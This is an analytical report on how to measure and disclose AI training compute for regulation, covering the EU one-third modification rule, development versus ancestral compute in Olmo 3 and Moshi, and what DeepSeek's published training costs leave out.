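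The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and probably used well over one-third of the original model's training compute to do so. Rush describes continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in *A technical report on Composer 2*. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and the rest from Cursor. If he meant compute, Cursor used about three times as much as the original model did, which is nine times the one-third threshold.

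If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, paragraph 64 sets a fallback limit: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP when it does not. The fallback is often much stricter than the ordinary limit. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and not classed as a systemic risk, the ordinary limit would be 10²⁴ FLOP, but the fallback is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about thirty times lower. An original provider that keeps its compute figure secret can therefore bring more of its downstream users under the rules.

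The one-third rule determines who has legal duties and does not change a model's ancestral compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier's duties cover only the modification, but the released weights still descend from the original model's training. The guidelines also do not specify whether to add up successive modifications, so a company might make three modifications of 20 percent each and argue that none exceeded the limit.

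### Dividing shared development compute

Development compute has to be divided between models, at least under a rule that counts the whole project, but ancestral compute does not, because each model has its own set of ancestors. Development compute is what accountants call a joint cost, meaning a cost that serves several products at once. Morrison and colleagues count 6,849,712 GPU-hours of development compute for Olmo 3, and published figures do not assign these hours to particular releases.

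The table shows the results of three ways of dividing them for the four Think and Instruct models. All figures are in thousands of GPU-hours and include each model's ancestral compute. The last column divides development compute in proportion to the ancestral totals.

| Model | Ancestral only | All development charged to each | Equal shares | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 257 | 7,106 | 1,969 | 873 |
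| 7B Instruct | 251 | 7,100 | 1,963 | 853 |
| 32B Think | 1,217 | 8,067 | 2,930 | 4,141 |
| 32B Instruct | 1,128 | 7,978 | 2,840 | 3,837 |

The fourth method, reporting by family, gives a single figure of 8,335 thousand GPU-hours for all four models. None of the columns adds up to that figure, because Think and Instruct each include the base they share. The 7B Instruct model's total is more than eight times as high under full charging as under proportional shares.

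**Attributing all of a project's compute to each model** follows Casper and colleagues' rule literally. A developer then gains nothing by moving compute between models in a project, but can still gain by splitting one project into two. This method also makes a small model look almost as compute-intensive as a large one. That is partly justified here, because Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the 32B model. However, the 7B Instruct model did not benefit from every experiment on the larger models.

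Under **equal shares**, a developer can lower the compute attributed to each model by releasing more models. The 7B Instruct model's own post-training took only 4,169 GPU-hours, but releasing a fifth model of that kind would cut every other model's share of development by about 342,000 GPU-hours. The count of four is also disputable, because the release included base models and several variants trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base.

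**Proportional shares** assign more development compute to the models with the longest training. A developer whose flagship is already above a threshold could therefore lower the totals of its smaller models by training the flagship for longer. The result also depends on which hours are counted, and more than one choice could reasonably be called proportional to the final runs. If the developer used only each model's own post-training hours, 32B Instruct would fall from 3.84 million to 1.54 million GPU-hours, while 32B Think would rise from 4.14 million to 6.83 million.

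**Reporting by family** removes any reason to shift compute between models in the same family. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families because closely related models often behave alike, so separate requirements for each could be redundant and impractical. A developer could still gain by choosing where the family ends. The 7B and 32B models share no weights, so a boundary based on ancestry would separate them and bring back the problem of dividing the compute from their joint development. A boundary based on the product name would keep them together, but the developer could easily change it.

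Records cannot show the right way to divide development compute among the models that share it, because no one can measure how much an ablation that helped four models helped each one. The most useful report would therefore give the ancestral compute of every released model and state the development compute as a single total for the family. An auditor could compare the family total with the cluster's records, and a regulator that needed a figure for each model could apply its own formula.

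### Hard cases

Suppose the Olmo team built its next-generation model on the existing 32B shared base and trained it for another 300,000 GPU-hours. The new model's ancestral compute would be 1,420,912 GPU-hours, and only 21 percent of that would be new. The old training also counts under paragraph 121. Under paragraph 23, the Commission might regard the result as the same model, unless the new training was large enough to count as another foundational pretraining run.

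Casper and colleagues suggest an exception for a developer's own recent open releases. Without it, the team could publish the base model first and leave out 79 percent of the total compute. Casper and colleagues also define a developer to include formal partnerships, so two companies working together could not avoid counting the compute behind an open checkpoint by passing it between them.

The old development compute is harder to handle because, if the earlier ablations also helped the new model, the developer would have to revise equal or proportional shares it had already reported.

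Each version of a continually updated model has its own ancestral total, so any reported total has to be tied to a specific checkpoint. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think ran for 21 days on 224 chips, or 112,896 GPU-hours if every chip ran the whole time. This extension alone exceeds the 96,561 GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues list for all of Think's own post-training. If their figure covers only the original Think, the updated model's total is about 1.33 million GPU-hours. If it already includes part of the extension, adding the two figures would count that part twice. An auditor would need the checkpoint's identifier to know which version their figure covers.

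The total also grows with small updates. A model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at release that gains 2 × 10²³ a month passes 10²⁵ in the third month. The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle and to notify it within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will. Ancestral compute can also fall if a developer withdraws a bad update and returns to the previous checkpoint, because the update's steps are no longer ancestors of the model it offers.

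*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning the Olmo 3 7B base on answers generated by 7B Instruct and, in one setting, also on reasoning generated by 7B Think. The compute attributed to the student is the 244,104 GPU-hours behind the base plus the student's own fine-tuning. The teachers' post-training is not included, because the student was trained on their outputs and did not inherit their weights.

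The Commission's rule also leaves out the compute used to train the teachers. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate reusable text, but they count the compute a fixed teacher uses to supply probabilities for each token during the student's training.

There is a good argument for counting more than a model's ancestral compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that distillation and synthetic data can improve a model considerably, while regulators' compute counts often miss them. A student's ancestral compute is a poor measure of how much it learned from a far larger teacher. But a rule that includes teachers still has to count shared steps only once. In the Olmo case, both teachers descend from the student's own base, so including their training adds only 16,624 GPU-hours, whereas adding their full totals would count the shared steps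 again and add 507,241.

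## What opened internal logs show about compute before release

Few developers have opened the internal logs of their development compute. The most detailed case is Moshi, a speech model with seven billion parameters. Kyutai, a privately funded laboratory in Paris, built it over nine months. For *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, Marta López-Rauhut and three other researchers from outside Kyutai analyzed the logs of 3,534 training runs.

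The whole project used 3.26 million GPU-hours, or 372 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one chip in use for a year). Final training took less than 4 percent of that, roughly 14 GPU-years. Design and tuning took 71 percent, ablations and safety analyses 11 percent, and debugging and failed runs almost 14 percent.

### How the researchers sorted the runs

Moshi has four components. Helium, a text-only language model, supplied the starting weights for the main model, which listens and speaks. A tokenizer converts sound into tokens and back. A data generator turned written scripts into spoken conversations for fine-tuning.

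The researchers calculated each run's compute as its duration times its number of chips. They then sorted the runs into five categories that they identified from the logs:

- debugging
- failed runs, whose results were too poor to use even for choosing settings
- design and tuning, including ideas that the team later dropped
- final training, with one definitive run for each component and training phase
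- ablations and safety analyses, done for the scientific paper and the release

Some of the boundaries are matters of judgment. The study counts tests of "inadequate architectural variants" as failed runs, but finding out that a variant is inadequate is part of design.

The study does not say who labeled each run or how they settled doubtful cases. The researchers explain in the appendices how they converted GPU-hours into electricity, emissions, water and minerals, but not how they sorted the runs. In the acknowledgements, they thank Alexandre Défossez, the first author of the paper that introduced Moshi, for extracting the data and answering questions about what it meant. The outside researchers therefore relied on an insider's account. An auditor would want a reason for each label, preferably one an engineer recorded when the run ended.

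The study's two versions show roughly how much the labels can shift. The earlier version attributed 75 percent of the project's compute to design and tuning, 8 percent to ablations and safety analyses, and just over 13 percent to debugging and failed runs. The revision moved three or four percent of the compute between categories, about as much as all the final training used. Final training stayed below 4 percent in both versions.

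Most of these shifts would not matter under the narrower counting rules, which exclude debugging, tuning and ablations. It matters more which runs count as final training, and the study does not decide this by weight ancestry. It includes the data generator's final runs, although Moshi learned from the generator's output and contains none of its weights. This makes little difference, because Helium and the main model's pretraining account for 94 percent of the final compute. A larger error is possible in the other direction, because the study does not list each run's starting checkpoint. A run labeled as design could therefore have passed its weights to a final run.

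The GPU-hours also include periodic tests during the runs, which took 10 percent of the compute, or more than 35 GPU-years. An auditor who applied the European Commission's exclusion for purely diagnostic work would subtract the tests in the final runs.

### What the Moshi count leaves out

The 3,534 runs do not include Helium's. Kyutai supplied only Helium's total compute and the compute of its final training. By the study's percentages, Helium took about 52 GPU-years, of which 8 were final training. Nobody outside Kyutai can divide the other 44 into tuning, failures and discarded branches. The study's overall percentages include those 44 GPU-years, most likely under design and tuning. If so, the true share of failed runs is higher than reported.

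Kyutai also rented extra machines for three months. The researchers omitted this "due to a lack of detailed data", according to a footnote. It is unclear whether the total excludes the compute on those machines or counts it as if it had run on the main cluster. The amount could be significant, since seven machines with eight chips each would provide 14 GPU-years over three months, as much as all the final training used.

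Comparing the logs with the cluster's capacity would reveal little about missing runs in this case. The main cluster had 1,016 chips, enough for about 760 GPU-years in nine months, and the recorded total is half of that. The researchers assume that the cloud company, Scaleway, gave the remaining capacity to other customers. Scaleway's usage records for Kyutai's account would be a much better check.

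The compute total also depends on the dates an auditor chooses. Kyutai did most of the ablations and safety analyses after training the final model. The ablations and analyses took about 41 GPU-years, three times as much as the final training, and a count that stopped at the end of the last final training run would miss most of them.

The study does not report FLOP. Its average chip utilization of 95 percent is a factor for estimating electricity use from a chip's maximum power, so an auditor who used it as the utilization in the hardware-based estimate would greatly overstate the compute.

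### Checking the largest runs first

Most of Moshi's compute went to a small share of its runs. Excluding Helium, about 460 runs, or 13 percent, used 89 percent of the compute. Most of these took more than a GPU-month each. Only 19 runs took more than three GPU-years each, and together they used 30 percent of the compute.

An auditor could therefore examine the 19 largest runs one by one, and with more time all 460. A random sample would work badly for these runs, because 100 runs picked at random would miss all of the largest 19 more than half the time. A random sample would be good enough for the other 3,000 or so runs, because they averaged about four GPU-days each.

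The team had 1,472 failed runs, 42 percent of all runs. It canceled most of them quickly, and only four took more than a GPU-year. An auditor could ask for evidence that those four failed, such as error curves and test scores, and check a sample of the rest. Ablation runs were fewer but larger. The study's earlier version counted 139, and twelve of them took more than a GPU-year.

Size alone does not identify the final runs. The main model's final pretraining took about 5 GPU-years, and all the other final runs in the logs together took less than one. So only one of the 19 largest runs could have been a final run, and the study labels the other 18 as some form of development. A developer that wrongly labeled one of those 18 as discarded could understate the model's ancestral compute by three GPU-years or more, which is at least a fifth of the reported final training.

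No fine-tuning run of the main model took more than a GPU-month, so an auditor who checked only runs above that size would miss the last stage of the released model's training. A better plan is to check every ancestor of the released weights, whatever its size, and then every large run that the developer says is not an ancestor.

A developer could split a large run into small ones by giving it a new identifier after each restart, so the auditor should join runs that continue from each other's checkpoints before ranking them. The ranking covers only the runs on the list, so the auditor should also check the cluster's usage records for missing runs. A missing run of three GPU-years would have filled Moshi's main cluster for about a day, so it should appear in those records.

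### Olmo 3

Morrison and colleagues counted the compute for Olmo 3 from the inside, as Jacob Morrison also worked on the model. Their breakdown, in thousands of GPU-hours, is as follows:

| Stage | Total | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 1,285 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481 | 62 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 300 | 21 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 67 | 2 | 97.1% |
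| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | 503 | 36 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | 910 | 80 | 91.3% |
| All stages | 8,335 | 1,485 | 82.2% |

Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs were so long, but it accounts for 41 percent of all development hours, more than any other stage. Preference training has one of the highest development shares but accounts for only 1 percent of those hours. An auditor looking for unreported compute should therefore start with pretraining and mid-training, which together make up three-quarters of the 6.85 million development hours.

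The paper attributes the large development share to the number of stages. Each stage has its own settings and data to choose, so a six-stage pipeline needs at least six rounds of experiments, compared with one for a pretraining-only project.

The study itemizes the final runs but gives development compute only as one total per stage. It does not report how many development runs there were, how the team logged them, or how it assigned them to stages. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a few runs dominate the totals, as they did for Moshi.

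The table leaves out another 4.9 million hours that the team used on the Frontier supercomputer to generate training data and filter out problems that were too easy. Morrison and colleagues report these hours separately because Frontier has AMD MI250X chips, whose hours are not comparable with those of the H100s used for training. Each MI250X contains two processors, which the study counts as separate chips. The study's emissions figure matches 4.9 million hours only at 200 watts per processor, so these are processor hours, equal to about 2.4 million whole-chip hours. An auditor who compared the study with an invoice for whole chips could therefore find a twofold discrepancy even if both were correct.

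Electricity use allows a rougher comparison across the two kinds of chip. Data generation used slightly more electricity than all the final runs combined. Including it in the total lowers the final runs' share from 19 to 16 percent.

The GPU-hours do not show whether the whole project exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. If the H100s averaged 40 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the 8.3 million hours would come to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 25 percent the total would be 0.75 × 10²⁵. Under a rule that counts the whole project, an auditor would need utilization records for the experiments as well as for the final runs.

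### BLOOM and the earlier OLMo models

Earlier researchers had measured development compute in less detail. BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights, built by more than a thousand researchers in a public workshop in 2021 and 2022. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports 1.08 million GPU-hours for the final training run. According to the model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), that run caused about 37 percent of the project's computing emissions, and smaller training runs, evaluation and other work caused the other 63 percent. López-Rauhut and colleagues report that the final run used 31 percent of the compute, counting only work on the cluster that ran it.

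*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, estimates that their whole development used 2,048 GPUs for about five months, or at most 7.5 million GPU-hours. The paper doesn't list individual runs, so we can't tell how much of that total went to final training.

The first study of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, has caused some confusion. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers 813 development runs and a series of models with up to 13 billion active weights. It reports that development had about half the impact of training. Its tables list 459 megawatt-hours for development and 913 for the final runs, so the final runs used two-thirds of the combined electricity.

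Several later papers treated the 50 percent as a share of the total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites the study for the claim that extra runs can account for "at least half of the total footprint". López-Rauhut and colleagues put the final runs at 50 percent. Even the Olmo 3 study by Morrison and colleagues, which shares two authors with the earlier study, puts development for the earlier models at about 50 percent of total compute. On the published figures, development's share of electricity rose from 33 percent for the earlier models to 81 percent for Olmo 3, a larger increase than Morrison and colleagues describe.

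The two-thirds share for final runs is also somewhat too high, because the table of final runs includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Those six used 84 megawatt-hours. Counting them as development lowers the released models' share to 60 percent.

Measured in GPU-hours, development took 41 percent of the study's total, or 680,000 of 1.65 million hours. But the remaining 970,000 hours are too few to cover all the final runs. Those runs used 913 megawatt-hours, which would mean an average of 940 watts per chip, and an H100 draws at most 840 watts even with the study's allowance for cooling and other overhead. The total may leave out hours from the LUMI supercomputer, where at least one of the listed models was trained instead. The electricity figures are therefore the safer basis for the comparison.

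### Estimates from company accounts

No frontier developer has opened its logs in this way, but a few have disclosed what they spend. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts.

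The accounts give only total spending on research compute, which was $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used its own earlier estimate of $5 billion. To find the share that went to final runs, it listed the models each company released, allowing one quarter between the spending and the release. It then estimated each model's training compute in FLOP, divided that by the chips' effective speed to get GPU-hours, and multiplied the hours by a rental price.

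Each step adds uncertainty. For pretraining, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Across those ranges, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Because MiniMax did not disclose enough about its video model Hailuo 02, the estimate of its training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6 to 12.2 percent.

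A share of spending is also different from a share of FLOP. Companies pay for chips whether or not the chips are busy, and Epoch AI notes that research tends to use them less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose final runs account for 10 percent of the spending and reach 40 percent utilization, while the rest reaches 20 percent. The final runs then account for 18 percent of the FLOP. Measuring in FLOP would therefore make the development share smaller, although Morrison and colleagues cite the same difference in efficiency and conclude that the share would be even larger.

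Epoch AI suggests that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic could provide more data. New accounts could replace an estimate of a company's total research spending with a reported figure, but they would not show the cost of each final run unless the company itemized it.

### What the studies can show about frontier developers

The estimates use different units, but each implies a ratio between the whole and the final runs:

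| Project or company | Measure | Final runs' share | Whole divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, up to 2025 | Electricity | 67% | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | Emissions | 37% | 2.7 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | Under 4% | Over 25 |

Final runs used less than half of the compute in every case except the first OLMo study. The ratios vary too much for an auditor to estimate a project's total by multiplying the compute of its final run by a standard factor. Even within Moshi, the ratio was about 6.5 for Helium, a fairly conventional language model, and about 40 for the main speech model. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the speech model's novelty. Developers of language models can use published scaling laws, which predict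 a large model's results from those of smaller models, while Kyutai had to run more of its speech experiments at full scale.

Kyutai was also a new laboratory, so its records begin close to the start of the work. An established developer builds on experiments from earlier models and could report a smaller ratio because it did the research under another project's name. This complicates any comparison with frontier companies, where many projects share staff, code and machines.

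Morrison and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's development share of 82 percent is within the 77 to 90 percent range that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the three companies. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the figures cover different things. Company research spending also includes synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released, while the 82 percent excludes data generation and covers only one model family.

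None of the log studies covers a frontier company's model, and all of them rely on records that developers chose to share. A company trying to stay below a threshold would have different incentives. The estimate for OpenAI covers a frontier company but has no data on individual runs or checkpoints. In that estimate, about $4.5 billion of research compute falls outside the final runs, and spending figures cannot show whether any of it trained weights that a released model inherited.

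## What published training figures leave out

Without a developer's logs, an auditor has to start from a published training figure, and the developer decides which runs that figure covers. In two well-known cases, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million for its language model V3 and $294,000 for R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Anyone can reproduce the arithmetic behind both figures, but each leaves out some of the compute that DeepSeek used to make the model.

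### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for training on longer documents and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2,788,000 hours on H800 chips. DeepSeek multiplied this total by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get $5,576,000, so the dollar figure is not a record of what the company paid.

The pretraining entry may be a calculation too. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly the reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours. This suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a typical rate by the token count instead of adding up the length of every job. If so, the figure leaves out time lost to crashes and restarts. DeepSeek reports no rollbacks, but it probably means deliberate ones, since 2,048 chips are unlikely to run for 54 days without a crash.

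DeepSeek discloses the main exclusions from its V3 figure, which covers only "official training" and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The statement gives no hours for the excluded work.

Two outside analyses suggest that the reported GPU-hours are plausible. In early 2025, Epoch AI used the formula 6ND to estimate 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, which implies the chips ran at about 23 percent of their peak speed. It found no evidence of underreporting and thought the run was, if anything, surprisingly expensive. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours from a scaling model, close to the reported 2.8 million. But its cost estimate for those hours is only $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, so GPU-hours are safer to compare than dollars.

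Both checks test whether a run of the reported size could have produced V3. They would give the same result even if DeepSeek had also trained and discarded ten other models of that size.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first published R1's training cost in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's cost appendix describes two rounds of training on 512 H800 chips. The first took about 198 hours and produced R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model, and the second took roughly 80 hours and produced R1. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

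The table adds the base model that R1 started from:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Published figure that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | V3 |
| V3 training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 | V3 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | R1 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | R1 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | R1 |
| Total | 2,930,000 | $5,860,000 | Neither |

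The $294,000 reported for R1 is therefore 5 percent of the total. More than two-thirds of the reported hours went to training R1-Zero, which is not an ancestor of R1. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek started R1 from the V3 base model and used some of R1-Zero's outputs as training data. The figure leaves out the training of V3, R1's largest ancestor. The European Commission's rule would count V3's training because R1 inherited its weights, but would let DeepSeek leave out R1-Zero's training because that model only supplied data.

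The figure also leaves out preparatory work. DeepSeek first experimented on A100 chips with a smaller model with 30 billion weights, and the results gave it the confidence to scale up. The appendix gives no hours for these experiments. Under the Commission's rule, DeepSeek could probably exclude them because they produced lessons learned by humans.

R1's figure is harder to check than V3's. Before DeepSeek published it, Epoch AI had estimated that everything after the base model cost about $1 million, including 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the first round of reinforcement learning. But at the peak speed Epoch AI assumed, 512 chips could perform only 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in the reported 198 hours, so the estimate and the reported hours cannot both be right. Epoch AI had taken the number of attempts per training step from DeepSeek's earlier work and called this its biggest source of uncertainty. A smaller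 number would explain the gap. To check a reinforcement-learning figure, an auditor needs to know how many attempts the model generated and how long they were.

### How the press and analysts read the figures

Many accounts treated the cost of the final training run as the cost of the model. When *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) introduces V3, it reports that the model was apparently trained for about $5.6 million, one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, but does not mention that this figure excludes research costs.

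A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported that DeepSeek "spent US$294,000 on training its R1 model" and set this beside a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. This compares the last 5 percent of one model's training with the whole training of others, and the story does not mention the cost of R1's base model. It describes R1's training as 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost only $82,000 at DeepSeek's price per chip-hour, so readers could not have worked out where the $294,000 came from.

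The summary at the top of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of making the model at $300,000, but the article itself says this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million headline figure wrong and compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They noted that one of V3's main innovations, a memory-saving form of attention, took months to develop. They also estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. heise's *DeepSeek* reported these objections along with DeepSeek's own caveat.

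The criticism applies more to the headlines than to DeepSeek, which had stated the exclusion in its report. The $1.6 billion in server spending is not a better estimate of V3's cost, because it doesn't show how much of the servers' use went to V3. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

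Casper and colleagues objected that V3's published cost left out its teacher, an R1-series model, and concluded that the true cost was much greater than $6 million. On DeepSeek's later figures, the additional training behind R1 took only about 5 percent of V3's reported hours. The teacher may have been an earlier version with a different cost, but if it was built on V3's base, adding all the compute behind it would count that base twice. The excluded research is probably a larger omission than the teacher's cost.

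Epoch AI's defense and the criticism from Patel and colleagues are compatible, since Epoch AI also noted that its estimates left out experiments.

### Gopher and three model reports from 2026

Developers were leaving out development compute long before DeepSeek. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP for training Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. The paper calls its compute figures a "best-effort lower bound" because they omit development and pre-emption, in which a scheduler takes machines away from a running job. However, the figures include recomputation to save memory, which raised the total by 33 percent. Without it, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The published figure is therefore too low for the whole project, but higher than the figure the Commission's rule would require for the same run, because the rule exempts recomputation.

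The introduction and pretraining chapter of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give token counts but no GPU-hours. The larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula 6ND gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. This estimate omits post-training, attention over texts of up to a million tokens, and any steps DeepSeek repeated. The report describes a mechanism that triggers a short rollback whenever the prediction error jumps, but that description does not give the number of steps lost.

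The boundary matters even more because of how DeepSeek post-trained V4. It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The Commission's exemption for teacher models would cover the specialists but not the final model's own post-training. If that post-training alone added 3.1 percent to V4-Pro's compute estimate, the total would pass the threshold.

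Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, state much more clearly what their compute figures cover for Evon v3.3, a model for English and eight Indian languages. They list GPU-hours for the "released lineage" and exclude tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations, translation and experimental branches. The entries for the released weights add up to about 53,200 GPU-hours. But Evon started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which is listed as an ancestor but has no entry for GPU-hours, so the total includes only the compute the Evon team added.

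The entries also differ in what time they include. For training on long documents, Raj and colleagues count all allocated cluster time, including startup and recovery. If this stage used 256 chips, as fine-tuning did, its 372 steps at the typical speed would take about 4,200 GPU-hours, but the reported figure is 4,977. For the main pretraining stage, the same calculation gives about 25,000 GPU-hours, which almost exactly matches the reported figure, so that entry probably leaves out most startup and recovery time.

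The main stage ran in two segments that overlapped by 123 steps, so the chips processed about 2.1 billion tokens twice. The last fine-tuning job reached step 2,665, but the next stage loaded the checkpoint from step 2,400, so the final 265 steps did not contribute to the released model's weights. An auditor could ask whether the listed GPU-hours include the repeated steps and the unused ones, because the list does not show this.

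*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours and 5.7 × 10²² FLOP for the "full training pipeline" of an Italian language model, and uses the total to show that the model is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The assessment covers four stages but does not specify whether the total includes failed runs or sweeps. Mid-training took 7 days on 64 chips, which would be about 10,750 GPU-hours, but the paper reports roughly 12,000. The difference could be rounding or a repeated run, but it hardly matters here because the model would need about 175 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

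### Five boundary choices

Compute can fall outside a reported figure in at least five ways. The table applies the Commission's guidelines to each.

| Boundary choice | Can an EU provider leave the compute out? | Innocent explanation | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting starts after some work is done | Yes, if the earlier work supplied only human lessons. No, if the model inherited its weights or used its private synthetic data. | The team began logging late. | Scheduler logs from before the start date; the checkpoint that the first counted run loaded |
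| A run belongs to another project or to "research" | The label makes no difference. The test is the same as for earlier work. | One experiment can help several models. | Billing accounts in the scheduler log; dated changes to labels; checkpoints loaded by later runs |
| A run gets a new identity after a restart | Yes, for an abandoned launch. No, for earlier steps whose weights the new run loaded. | The software assigns a new identifier whenever a job resumes. | A first step number above zero; the checkpoint loaded at the restart |
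| A teacher model or data generation counts as a separate stage | Yes, for training the teacher. No, for generating private data. | The teacher is also a product, or serves several models. | Dataset manifests that name the generating model; logs of generation jobs |
| A partner did the work, or someone released it openly beforehand | No, for inherited weights, whoever trained them. Yes, for generating publicly accessible data. | Many projects build on open models. | Comparison of the starting weights with published files; release dates; contracts; the partner's scheduler log |

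California's and New York's definitions would probably let a developer leave out much more of the early work than the rule from Casper and colleagues would.

Some gaps come only from poor records. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports 2,020 GPU-hours but leaves out a warm-up period on a shared cluster because nobody recorded its use. Some early training jobs also had no central log. If average use was the same throughout as in the later period, the total would be 2,146 GPU-hours, about 6 percent more. A reader who saw only the published total could not tell this gap from a deliberate omission, but the cluster operator might still have the missing records.

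The project label is the hardest of these choices to judge. DeepSeek tested V3's memory-saving attention in V2, its previous model. Research on it could reasonably be counted under V2, but V3 benefited too, and there is no way to determine from records how to divide it between the two models.

Restarts are easier to account for if the team logs them. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) lists 627.0 worker hours for one set of runs, including resumed workers, compared with 624.5 hours of pure training. Restarts and other overhead therefore added less than half a percent. The paper also reports that some failed attempts in earlier experiments lack complete timing. An auditor who counted only the last identifier of each resumed run could miss much more than half a percent, especially if the developer had deleted the earlier records or never linked them to the run.

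Counting compute used by partners requires records from more than one company. If DeepSeek and High-Flyer share chips, as Patel and colleagues describe, an auditor of DeepSeek would need the usage records for both companies' accounts.

An auditor can deal with most of these choices by tracing the released weights back through earlier checkpoints, because giving a run a new start date, label or identifier does not change which checkpoint it loaded.

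### What a usable disclosure would state

A disclosure should first state the earliest and latest checkpoints it covers, the dates, and whether the hours are allocated time or only time spent training. It should then name each thing the total excludes and give its GPU-hours, or state that they are unknown. It should also list the run identifiers used in the scheduler log and experiment tracker, so that an auditor can find the jobs behind the total.

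The fourth item is a development multiplier, which is the sum of ancestral and development compute divided by ancestral compute. The developer has to supply it because the ratios measured so far range from 1.5 to more than 25.

*DeepLoop* (2026), a research paper on language-model design, shows that the figures behind a similar ratio can be disclosed briefly. It lists about 3,700 GPU-hours for the published language-modeling experiments and 7,000 for exploratory work left out of the paper. The total of 10,700 is 2.9 times the published part.

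Other reporting formats give less information about compute. Ettinger and colleagues reported elapsed time for Olmo 3 because they thought a single dollar figure was less representative. Elapsed time shows the time spent on sweeps, evaluation and dealing with unstable machines, but readers also need the number of chips to calculate compute.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reproduces a checklist on which authors should disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more compute than the reported experiments. They can do so without giving a separate amount for the unreported work. The paper answers "Yes" to the checklist's main question, whether it provides enough information about compute, but its total for the original runs is an estimate because the team did not record how long each run took.

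For R1, a usable disclosure would report the 147,000 GPU-hours used after the V3 base model, list the base model's 2,783,000 hours separately, and state that R1-Zero supplied data but no weights. DeepSeek has published enough information for this disclosure. An auditor would also need run identifiers to find the jobs and the hours on A100 chips to calculate the multiplier, but the cost appendix contains neither.

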